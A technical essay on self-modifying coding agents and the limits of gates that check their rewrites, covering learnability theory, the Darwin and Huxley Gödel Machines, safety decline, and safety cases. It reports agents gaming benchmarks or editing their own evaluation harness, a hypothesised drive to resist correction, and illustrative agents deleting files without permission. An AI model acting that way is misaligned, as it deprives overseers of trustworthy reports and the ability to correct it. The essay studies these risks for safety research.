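Here $U$ and $D$ do not commute. If we start with suite A, applying $D$ and then $U$ gives a state with suite B, while applying $U$ and then $D$ gives zero. But the projector onto the states where the rule is on commutes with all three operators. The agent has modified its tests and kept a property that could serve as its identity. Perrier's second result only restricts which projectors can survive, as Perrier acknowledges before drawing the stronger conclusion.

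The claim that self-modification needs a supplement depends on a definition. Perrier asserts without proof that an update has nothing to act on unless there is a preserved projector. Rotating a plane by 90 degrees preserves no projector of the required kind, yet the operation is well-defined. The claim about lost identity needs the further assumption that the update changes every property by which we might recognise the system. Given that assumption, the conclusion follows without any algebra.

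Perrier also classifies the Darwin Gödel Machine inconsistently, listing it among systems that keep their benchmark fixed and later among those that can modify their own tests.

A weaker version of the argument is right. The inequality $J(q) > J(p)$ compares two programs by one standard. If each rewrite could also replace $J$, every version could be an improvement by its own standard while the agent got steadily worse by the original one. Perrier cites Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's observation that anyone who builds a Gödel machine must either accept an endless series of evaluators or declare one fixed. Engineers judging whether the coding agent has improved face the same choice.

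### Whether the worst case matters

The theorems show that every gate fails on some rewrite, but that rewrite might be one no real agent would propose. Moser and colleagues describe these as worst-case results that don't rule out useful gates for restricted settings.

Experience with the halting problem supports this reply. Moshe Vardi, writing as editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, describes Terminator, a tool that can prove that many real programs halt and has found subtle errors in Microsoft software. He says most programs that halt do so for simple reasons, because programmers almost never think of deep ones. One exception is a short program that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Nobody knows whether this program halts for every positive starting number.

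Mathematicians have also asked how common the hard cases are among all programs. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) prove that, for Turing machines whose tape has a left end, an algorithm can settle the halting problem for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs get larger. But this is because nearly all of these programs soon run off the end of the tape.

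Valmari studies testers that answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and are never wrong. The paper finds that, for any such tester, the share of hard cases among comment-free C++ programs paired with their inputs never shrinks to zero. The share that the proof guarantees depends on the length of a program that contains the tester, and it can be extremely small. For a length of 1,000 bytes, it is about $10^{-2411}$. We can't conclude much about a coding agent from either result, because the agent's rewrites are not random strings of code.

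Engineers can also choose designs that are easier to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that no single program can check every possible AI system, but note that designers can build infinitely many safe systems from parts and operations already proved safe. They also propose a filter for any model that always halts. A judging function checks each output, and if an output fails, the filter replaces it with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output passes the judge, but somebody still has to write a good judge, and the model must not be able to rewrite the filter.

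Melo and colleagues add that if a model always halts and its input has a fixed length, one could in principle test every input. Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that no program can certify a safety property for all finite machines at once, but a gate only has to check one rewrite on the machine that will run it. The number of tests is a bigger obstacle, since a 100-bit input has about $10^{30}$ possible values.

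The objection is therefore correct that undecidability alone does not show that any particular gate will fail. A gate that rejects every rewrite it cannot analyse stays sound, and engineers can measure how many useful rewrites it rejects. That number could be small if the agent has to write code that is easy to analyse, but Vardi's explanation depends on human programmers and may not apply to code that no person wrote. Tools like Terminator also check precise properties such as halting, whereas nobody has a precise definition of being better at fixing bugs. The objection does not apply to the six-task example, because its four programs are simple and always halt.

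## Whether a self-modifying learner can still learn

Most practical gates test a rewrite on a sample of tasks, and the results are used to predict how it will do on others. This prediction can be wrong if the agent also rewrites how it learns. A coding agent that makes its learning method flexible enough to memorise past bugs can score perfectly on those bugs without getting better at fixing new ones. Statistical learning theory studies when results on a sample carry over to new cases.

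### PAC learnability and VC dimension

Suppose the coding agent uses only a patch's size to predict whether the patch will break something. Its training data are past patches with known outcomes, and it has a family of predictors to choose from. A predictor's training error is the share of the training patches it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it will be wrong about a new patch from the same source.

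A family of predictors is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learning method works for any tolerance $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ above zero. This means that, with some finite number of examples $m$, the method finds a predictor whose true error is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest in the family, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee is "distribution-free" because the same $m$ must work for every possible source of data.

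Whether a family meets this standard depends on its capacity, usually measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points on which the family can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. For example, the family of rules "a patch breaks something if it changes at least $k$ lines" has VC dimension 1. A single patch can get either answer, depending on $k$, but for two patches of different sizes, no $k$ gives yes for the smaller and no for the larger.

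A more flexible predictor calculates a polynomial in the patch's size and outputs yes when the result is positive. A polynomial of degree $d$ can fit any pattern of outputs on $d+1$ patches of different sizes. It changes sign at most $d$ times, so it cannot fit a strictly alternating pattern on $d+2$. The VC dimension is therefore $d+1$.

If a family has VC dimension $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the training error and true error of all its predictors differ by at most

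$$c\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If we ignore $c$ and the logarithm, 1,000 patches give these limits:

| Degree | Capacity | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1 |

The bound in the last row guarantees nothing, because two error rates can never differ by more than 1. A polynomial of degree 999 can fit any outcomes for 1,000 patches of different sizes, even outcomes chosen by coin toss.

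### The reachable family

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, the first version of *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that can raise the degree by itself. They divide what it can change into five parts:

- the learning algorithm, such as when training stops;
- the representation, which is the family of predictors it chooses from;
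- the architecture, such as which inputs and memories connect to which parts;
- the substrate, meaning the kind of computer it runs on;
- the metacognitive rule that proposes and approves changes, which includes the gate.

The agent makes a change when it can prove that the change raises its utility immediately, a weaker standard than a Gödel machine's.

Now take every family of predictors that the agent could reach through such changes, and pool them into one large family $\mathcal{G}$. The main theorem states that distribution-free learnability survives self-modification if and only if

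$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) < \infty.$$

If the capacity of $\mathcal{G}$ is at most $K$, the limit above applies to all the predictors in $\mathcal{G}$ at once, so it holds however the agent rewrites itself. An agent that picks the predictor with the lowest training error in its current family will come close to the best in that family, given enough data.

For the other direction, suppose the capacity is infinite and the agent has 1,000 examples. Then there is a set of 2,000 points on which $\mathcal{G}$ can produce every pattern of answers. Suppose the data are drawn uniformly from these points, and a coin toss decides the right answer for each. The agent sees at most half of the points and can only guess the rest, so its error averages at least 25%, although some predictor in $\mathcal{G}$ makes no errors. The same construction works for any number of examples, so no number is enough.

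The first version of the paper limited the capacity of each reachable family separately, which is not sufficient. If each version of the agent contains exactly one polynomial, and a rewrite can replace it with any other, then each family has a VC dimension of 0, but the agent can fit any data by rewriting itself. The revised theorem rules this out by limiting the capacity of all reachable families pooled together.

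The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent predicts well, because it only compares the agent with the best predictor in its current family. A rewrite could replace a good family with one that contains a single bad predictor, and the agent would meet the guarantee by matching that predictor perfectly.

Wang and colleagues show that a plausible-looking utility function can take an agent past the boundary. If utility rewards a close fit to the training data and adds a bonus for capacity, the agent always has a reason to raise its capacity. The bonus is artificial, but removing it doesn't solve the problem. An agent rewarded only for fit stops adding capacity once it fits the data perfectly, but if the outcomes of 1,000 patches are pure chance, a perfect fit takes a polynomial of degree about 500. With more patches the degree would rise in proportion, so the limit on the difference between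 training and true error would never shrink.

Most other kinds of change matter only if they alter the reachable family. If its capacity is infinite, no learning algorithm can restore the guarantee. Moving to a different computer changes only the speed, unless the new one has too little memory. For example, the family of rules "at least $k$ lines" has a capacity of 1, but a machine with three bits of memory can store only eight values of $k$. Every real computer can store only finitely many values, but 64 bits can distinguish far more patch sizes than will ever occur.

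### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two checks to keep an agent on the safe side of the boundary. The first requires the new predictor's error on held-out data, which the agent did not train on, to be lower than the old one's by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. The term $\tau$ is the improvement the engineers want from each rewrite, and $\varepsilon$ is the most by which held-out error and true error can plausibly differ. The second check requires the new family to lie within a fixed larger family of capacity at most $K$.

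With high probability, the error estimates are all within $\varepsilon$ of the true errors, in which case every rewrite the gate accepts lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. The new predictor's true error can exceed its held-out error by at most $\varepsilon$, and the old predictor's true error can be below its held-out error by at most $\varepsilon$. Subtracting both from the required improvement of $2\varepsilon + \tau$ leaves $\tau$.

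The gate also rejects many real improvements. With a capacity of 10 and 1,000 held-out examples, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1 if we again ignore constants, so a rewrite passes only if it lowers the error by more than 20 percentage points. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would take 100,000 examples. The number of accepted rewrites is also limited. If the agent starts with a true error of 30%, the best predictor under the cap has a true error of 10%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 rewrites.

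The cap lets engineers use the same held-out data for any number of rewrites. The limit covers every predictor under the cap, including ones the agent proposes after learning which earlier proposals passed. This holds only if the engineers fix the cap and the margins before anyone looks at the held-out data.

Wang and colleagues suggest letting the cap grow in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$ as data accumulate. With 1,000 examples, the cap would be about 32 and the limit on the difference in errors would be 0.18. With a million examples, the cap would be 1,000 and the limit 0.03. An agent could therefore become steadily more complex and more reliable, as long as its data grow much faster than its capacity. The guarantee also requires that the agent either cannot edit the gate or keeps the cap in every edit it makes.

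The first version of the paper reports a small experiment, which the revised version omits. An agent raised the degree of a polynomial model step by step, up to 30, with 150 training examples, 60 held-out examples and 1,000 test examples. The experimenters had flipped 35% of the labels at random. Under the two-gate rule, the agent accepted a few early changes and then stopped, with a test error of 0.350. Another agent accepted any increase in capacity that did not raise its training error, and ended with a test error of 0.409. Even a perfect predictor would disagree with about 35% of the labels, so the two-gate agent did about as well as possible.

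This is weak evidence for the cap. The experiment's cap was 31, so if capacity is the degree plus one, the cap excluded nothing and only the held-out test filtered rewrites. The theoretical margin was also unusable, because with 60 held-out examples and $c = 1$, $\varepsilon$ would be about 0.75 and no rewrite could pass. The experiment used a constant of 0.1 instead, without a proof that the guarantee holds for a value that small.

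### How far the assumptions hold

A coding agent can easily break the assumption that all the data are independent draws from one fixed source, because users may send it harder bugs once it improves. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* calculates how much such shifts reduce the guaranteed gains from updates that have passed a test. It measures a shift by the largest change in the probability of any set of tasks. If five updates each guarantee a gain of 0.03, but the mix of tasks shifts by 0.02 each time, the guaranteed total falls from 0.15 to 0.05. If the shifts are larger than the gains, no improvement is guaranteed.

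Wang and colleagues have a related result for agents that change how they train. The expected gap between training error and true error stays small if the sizes of all the training steps add up to less than a fixed limit. But the revised proof holds only if replacing one training example does not alter the training schedule. An agent that adjusts its schedule in response to how training is going would usually violate this condition.

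The theory also considers one kind of change at a time, while a real agent may make several. A polynomial of degree 1 in one input has a capacity of 2. Adding only a second input raises the capacity to 3, and raising only the degree, to 9, gives 10. Making both changes gives 55. A cap of 10 on each kind of change would allow both, so engineers would have to limit the capacity of the whole system. Wang and colleagues agree, and say that finding a usable estimate of that capacity is an open problem.

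Very large neural networks are the hardest case for the theory. For a common type of network with $W$ parameters, the known upper limit on capacity is roughly $W \log W$. A network with a million parameters could therefore have a capacity above ten million, and the formula would guarantee nothing even with ten million examples. Yet such networks often predict new cases well. A learner with infinite or enormous capacity has no guarantee that holds for every possible source of data, but it can still do well on the data it encounters.

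Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized model may generalise well, but an agent that expands its capacity over hundreds of rewrites accumulates risk. Their theorem doesn't support this, because the limit depends on the capacity of the reachable family, not on the number of rewrites. Their evidence that risk accumulates is the polynomial experiment.

Engineers can also test a rewrite without knowing its capacity. If they draw 1,000 fresh examples after the agent finishes a rewrite, the measured error will be within about 0.043 of the true error with 95% confidence, however complex the agent is. For each further rewrite, they need new examples or a correction for reusing the old ones. A gate can therefore still check what the agent has learned when the reachable family is unlimited, even though no one can guarantee in advance that the agent will learn.

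### Staying correctable

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that tests of present behaviour cannot establish that a self-modifying agent is safe. In their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, they also want the agent to be "teachable", meaning that after any permitted series of rewrites it can still learn from human corrections and apply them to new cases.

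A self-modifying agent could lose the ability to learn while still behaving well. Suppose engineers correct it in 20 cases where it deleted files without asking. An agent with too much capacity can learn the 20 cases as exceptions and go on deleting files without asking elsewhere. An agent that no longer distinguishes between asking and not asking can't learn the lesson at all. An agent could also become less sensitive to corrections. If each correction used to move it halfway to the right answer and now moves it a thousandth of the distance, it needs about 700 corrections to make the progress it used to make with one.

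The learnability theorem covers only the first of these failures. An agent with a single fixed predictor has a capacity of 0, so it passes the capacity check, but no correction can change it. A gate that protects teachability would therefore need both an upper limit on capacity and a lower limit on how much the agent responds to corrections.

Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent a fixed batch of corrections and measuring whether its behaviour improves on cases outside the batch. Engineers could run this test on a copy of the agent after every rewrite. Another proposal is to reserve some of the agent's parameters for corrections, so that ordinary training cannot use them up. Wang and colleagues accept that this may reduce performance somewhat and compare it to keeping a safe braking distance.

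They also hypothesize that some agents will have a reason to become less teachable, much as a realistic agent has a reason to resist changes to its goals. In response to critics who prefer hard limits on an agent's actions, they say that such limits are necessary but don't ensure that the agent will learn from later corrections.

Wang and colleagues' experiment, which they present as a toy illustration, does not establish that further training makes a model harder to correct. They trained a small classifier either up to a limit or well past it, and its accuracy was almost the same (91.7% and 91.5%). The same corrections then improved results on held-out cases by 0.0050 for the first model and 0.0044 for the second, a difference much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033.

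Teachability is also limited as a safety standard because a teachable agent can learn from bad corrections as well as good ones. Anyone who gains control of the feedback could teach the agent to do harm. The standard therefore makes sense only if the channel through which people correct the agent is also protected.

### What a successful update guarantees

An agent that passes every test after its first rewrite may still be unable to improve again. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proves this with an example of four equally likely tasks. The original agent solves one task. Its first rewrite solves that task and a second one, which raises the score from 0.25 to 0.5, so the gate correctly accepts it. In one version of the example, the next rewrite solves a third task, while in the other, no later rewrite changes any result.

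The two versions are identical up to and including the first successor, so no test of the original agent, the rewrite or the gate could distinguish them at that stage. They differ in what the successor's own rewrites will do. The construction shows that one validated gain doesn't imply future progress, though it doesn't show how often real agents reach such a dead end.

It also does not show that later rewrites will do harm. The same paper proves that guaranteed gains add up if every update passes its validation rule and the tasks stay the same. The rule requires improvement on tasks the agent used to fail to outweigh possible losses on those it used to solve. If each update has at most a 0.1% chance of passing wrongly, then 50 updates have at most a 5% chance of including one that did. These chances can be added because each update is tested anew against its immediate predecessor, so later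 updates are not accepted on the strength of the first success.

These tests need more runs as the agent gets better. Let $u$ be the gap between the agent's average reward and the maximum. In the worst case, with a fixed failure rate, the number of runs that any reliable test needs grows at least in proportion to $1/u$. In the paper's example, the number of tasks and the number of repetitions its method uses each grow roughly as $1/u^2$, so reducing the gap from 10% to 1% would multiply each by about 100.

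A test on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, shows that a gate can reject many adequate changes when it has too little evidence. A fixed language model proposed 288 changes to the software around it. The gate had 48 validation tasks for each group of proposals and accepted two proposals in total. The experimenters then ran all the valid proposals on separate tasks, three times each. They estimated that between 26% and 39% of the proposals, depending on how the model generated them, met the target for improvement and limited change. These estimates are very uncertain, and the target was loose enough that a change could meet it without producing an overall gain.

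The experimenters examined three promising candidates more closely and confirmed an overall gain of at least 5.5 percentage points for one that the gate had rejected. In the original validation, its estimated improvement on failed tasks was 14.6 points, well above the required 5. The gate rejected it because, with so few tasks, the lower end of the confidence interval was only 3.8 points.

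## How the models fit systems that now modify themselves

Several research groups have built coding agents that rewrite their own code. A theorem applies to one of these agents only if the agent meets the theorem's assumptions, and the designers were trying to raise test scores rather than meet those assumptions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues argue that nobody can prove in practice that a change to a coding agent will help, so they rely on tests. The effect of a change depends on the agent's language model and on the task. For example, a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

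The system starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. This agent is the first entry in an archive. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. An analysis of the parent's test logs produces a proposal for one new feature.
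3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent that scores worse than its parent can still join the archive and may lead to a better one. In one run, new agents scored below their parents at rounds 4 and 56, but their descendants included an agent that outscored all its predecessors.

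After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view a file a few lines at a time, replace single strings instead of whole files, and make several attempts at a task before another model chose the best one. The language model never changed.

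Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with one part removed at a time. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept no archive and always built on the latest working version, one bad change made further progress harder.

The scores from the search itself are somewhat too high, because the best of many agents is partly lucky. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, compared with 30.7% on the full benchmark. Tests on a benchmark or model that the search had not used are better evidence:

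| Test of the best agent | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| The same, tested with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The agent scored higher in all four tests, so it had not simply memorised its benchmark. But the gain in the second row is small.

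All agents ran in isolated sandboxes with limited network access and strict time limits. The archive recorded where each code change came from. The experimenters monitored the changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But in a separate experiment on reducing a model's false claims, one agent raised its score without solving the intended problem.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

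An agent that writes good code may still be bad at producing better agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore value an agent by its descendants. They borrow the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. If $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves, the value of $a$ is

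$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big],$$

the expected score of the best agent in the clade. CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Nobody knows this value in advance, so the system estimates it as the share of all tests taken so far in the clade that were successful.

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 and 22. Agent B solves 24, but its children solve 33 and 36. A's clade has passed 72 of 180 tests, or 40%, and B's has passed 93, or 52%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to pick A as the next parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to pick B.

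The Huxley-Gödel Machine also uses its tests more efficiently. After each test, it decides whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one, rather than giving each new agent a whole batch of tasks. An agent that keeps failing soon stops receiving tests. With the settings used in the experiments, the number of agents grows roughly as the number of tests to the power 0.6, reaching about 16 after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

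Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, which has the best agent so far propose the next change (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). All three started from the same agent and had up to 800 tests.

| | Original agent | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
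| Processor hours | – | Repeated errors | 1,231 | 517 |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours | – | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

The reduction in processor time is large, but the lead in accuracy on SWE-bench is much less certain because it is only two tasks out of 60 (34 versus 32, or 56.7% versus 53.3%).

There is better evidence that the clade estimate helps predict an agent's later success. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, its correlation with the best score among an agent's descendants was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure, when agents with more tests counted for more. When every agent counted equally, the correlations were closer, at 0.51 and 0.41. To avoid circularity, the experimenters left out the branch containing the best descendant when they calculated the clade estimate.

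In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent solved 40.1% of the 207 tasks in a related benchmark that were new to it. The original agent solved 34.8% of these. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the resulting agent. On SWE-bench-Live, a newer benchmark that models are less likely to have seen in training, the resulting agent scored 27.0% with a different model, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader.

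The paper also proves that anyone who knew the true CMP of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses none of a fixed budget while each rewrite uses one unit. The theorem therefore applies to a simplified version of Schmidhuber's original machine, which has a single life, earns rewards throughout it and loses time while it searches. The theorem also requires the true CMP, so it doesn't show how good the decisions are when a system has only an estimate.

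The assumption that only the final agent matters leaves out any damage that intermediate agents do. This omission may be acceptable in a sandbox, but not for an agent that modifies itself while it works for customers.

### Whether safety declines

Both systems select agents for their coding ability. An agent could improve at coding while losing behaviour that nobody scores, such as refusing harmful requests.

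Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that changed their models, memories, tools or workflows, and found that all four kinds of change could make them less safe. A model trained on data it had generated itself became less safe, even though the data contained nothing openly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards did not fully restore its original behaviour. A harmless-looking change to a workflow, such as adding a step that combines several answers, could also increase the share of unsafe responses.

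The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes how two of these routes can weaken an agent's values. Training a model on its own output can make it refuse fewer unsafe requests, and an agent's stored experience can contain unsafe patterns that override its original constraints.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines memory more closely. The agents used ReasoningBank, a system that stores lessons from earlier tasks and retrieves them for later ones. The experimenters tested them on the safety benchmarks BrowserART, for web browsing, and SafeAgentBench, for household tasks, and inspected cases in which a retrieved memory made a safe response unsafe. Some of these memories were harmless in themselves, such as instructions for lighting something, which are useful in one situation and dangerous in another. According to the paper, the memories push the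 agent towards acting when it should refuse because they describe actions.

The coding agent could make the same mistake. If it fixes a bug by clearing an old build folder, it might save the note "if the build fails, delete the folder and start again". This is good advice when a program can recreate the folder, but in a repository where the folder holds a customer's only copy of some data, following it would destroy that data.

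These results show that safety can decline without an attacker or a harmful example. They don't show how fast it would decline in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes its tools and workflow but keeps its model fixed, or whether a gate that included safety tests would catch the decline. Such a gate would have to check the agent's memory and workflow as well as its actions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that controls that block an unsafe action usually don't repair the memory or workflow that led to it. If a monitor stops the coding agent from deleting the folder but leaves the note in place, the agent may try again the next day.

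### How much AI research AI systems do

AI companies also use their models to develop new ones, on a much larger scale. Anthropic has published figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

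To calculate this, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and models carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that there is no standard method for such measurements.

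Outsiders can't easily check the figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

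In such a company, the successor is a newly trained model, and people still decide whether to train and release it. The index measures how much of the work a model does, so a high figure doesn't imply that the model controls those decisions. But people see only a small part of the work. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

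### What the systems may change and what checks the changes

Everitt and colleagues' agent can adopt any policy it can name, and a Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have less freedom, because they can edit their own Python code but not the language model, the archive or the rule for picking parents. These limits should also prevent them from editing the gate, as most of the positive results require. However, the paper's ethics statement lists the agent's codebase "and evaluation harnesses", the software that runs the tests, as open to modification. If agents could edit that software, they could edit their own gate.

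Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. A gate that tests each version before it starts work would not test these changes.

Python can express any computation, so the theorem that no program can be a gate that is both sound and complete applies to any automated gate for these agents. The theorem matters little in practice because neither system claims to have such a gate. Both systems test agents on a limited number of tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also imposes strict time limits. These conditions are close to the bounded case in which Moser and colleagues show that an exact gate is possible. But their gate calculates each score exactly, whereas an agent built on a language model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so their result applies only by analogy.

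Their example in which the true score falls while the measured score rises is more relevant, because it requires only a time limit and a test that ignores slow solutions. It does not show that the Darwin Gödel Machine has this problem. Engineers could find out by retesting the agents in the archive with a longer time limit.

The guarantee that a series of accepted rewrites always improves an agent does not apply, because the archive accepts agents that are worse than their parents. The closest equivalent to an improvement gate is the final choice of the best agent, which relies on the same tasks that guided the search. The two-gate rule would require far more evidence. With 200 tasks and a capacity of only 10, a single rewrite would have to gain about 45 percentage points, ignoring constants, to be accepted, while the whole SWE-bench run gained 30.

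### Goals, predictions and limits

The theorem that a realistic agent keeps its goals assumes the agent has a utility function and chooses its successor by expected utility. The agents in these systems meet neither condition. Their instructions are text, and how they act on it depends on the language model. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, and we can't use it to predict that they will keep their goals or resist correction.

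We could instead treat the whole search as the agent and the benchmark score as its utility. That goal stays fixed as long as the search can't modify the test software. But it is the wrong goal to preserve if the score doesn't measure what the designers intended, as in the experiment on false claims.

Tětek and colleagues' result that small tolerated errors can grow over many successors also assumes a utility function, so it applies to these systems only by analogy. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive provides a remedy for such errors, because every earlier agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent again. SICA and the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive have less protection against a bad line of descent.

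Neither system predicts the effects of a rewrite by reasoning about it. Because they don't try to prove anything, Löb's theorem is no obstacle to them, but they also lack the certainty that a Gödel machine would have. The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closest to looking ahead. It tests an agent's descendants, which can reveal whether the agent will produce better successors even when tests of the agent alone can't. Engineers could use the same method to check whether an agent's descendants still refuse harmful requests, though the published experiments measured only coding.

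If an agent's code can be any length, the agent could store answers to any number of past tasks. The capacity of the reachable family would then be infinite, and by the learnability theorem no guarantee could hold for every source of data. Even if code is limited to 100 kilobytes, there are about $2^{800{,}000}$ possible programs, so the capacity could be as high as 800,000, which makes the guarantee useless for a benchmark with a few hundred tasks. The theorem is also about yes-or-no predictions and applies to writing patches only by analogy. Tests on new benchmarks remain the best evidence that these agents learned something general.

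The limits on computing also make the argument from unpredictability hard to test. A run of 80 rounds is far too short to tell whether the agents would keep producing surprises the gate was not designed for.

### Assessing the coding agent

Suppose the engineers want their coding agent to rewrite itself 80 times, and then plan to release the best version to customers. The agent may edit its code, tools and memory, but not its language model. It works on an isolated machine. The gate runs elsewhere and tests each version on 200 old bugs, with ten minutes for each. The original fixes 50% of the bugs, and the best version fixes 60%.

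The engineers should first identify what can change after the test. The agent will keep saving notes once it is in use, and the gate's tests will not have covered the effects of those notes. The engineers could freeze the memory at release or rerun the tests after every large addition to it. We assume they freeze it.

The score of 60% is also weak evidence, because if all 80 versions had an even chance of fixing each bug, the best one would still typically score about 59%. The engineers therefore test the original and the chosen version on 1,000 new bugs. The original fixes 50% and the chosen version fixes 55%, so the true improvement is between about 1 and 9 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

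They then double the time limit to 20 minutes. The original now fixes 58% of the new bugs and the chosen version 57%, so most of the gain came from speed. The rewrites may even have removed some slow but thorough methods. Whether the chosen version is an improvement depends on how long customers will wait.

As for the goals, the engineers should count only fixes that pass tests the agent can't see, rather than closed reports. They should also test behaviour that the score leaves out, such as asking before deleting files. Suppose the chosen version asks in all 300 test cases. If these resemble real cases, the engineers can be 95% confident that it will fail to ask less than 1% of the time. But if such cases come up 10,000 times a year, a failure rate just below 1% would still allow almost 100 unauthorised deletions a year. Denying the agent permission to delete files would be safer than relying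 on it to ask.

Finally, the engineers let the chosen version rewrite itself ten more times in isolation and run the same tests on the successors. Three of the ten delete files without asking. This doesn't make the chosen version itself any worse, but it would be unwise to let it keep modifying itself without supervision.

The evidence supports releasing one version, with a frozen memory and no permission to delete, for use on bugs like those in the tests. It doesn't support any claim about version 81. The theorems about goals and trust didn't contribute to this conclusion. The learning theory gave a reason to use new bugs, and the results on time limits gave a reason to double the limit.

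### Safety cases

An assessment like this is a small version of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures can be deadly.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

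Unlike the coding agent's gate, the proposal covers training, which alters the model itself. The gate tests every rewrite, whereas one safety case covers a whole training run with a great many small changes to the model. The safety case therefore has to rely heavily on what happens during the run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include penalising models that exploit their tests, attacking the sandbox to find its weaknesses, and storing records of agents' activity in a form nobody can alter.

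IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could stop the run. This resembles several gates that must all accept. If each of three reviewers misses a serious flaw 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they all rely on the same document and it omits the flaw, all three could miss it close to 100% of the time.

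Two other parts of the proposal have close parallels in the theory. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically, so a missing verdict counts as a rejection. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or score other models. This matters because a model can pick up goal drift from its predecessor's record, as Menon and colleagues found.

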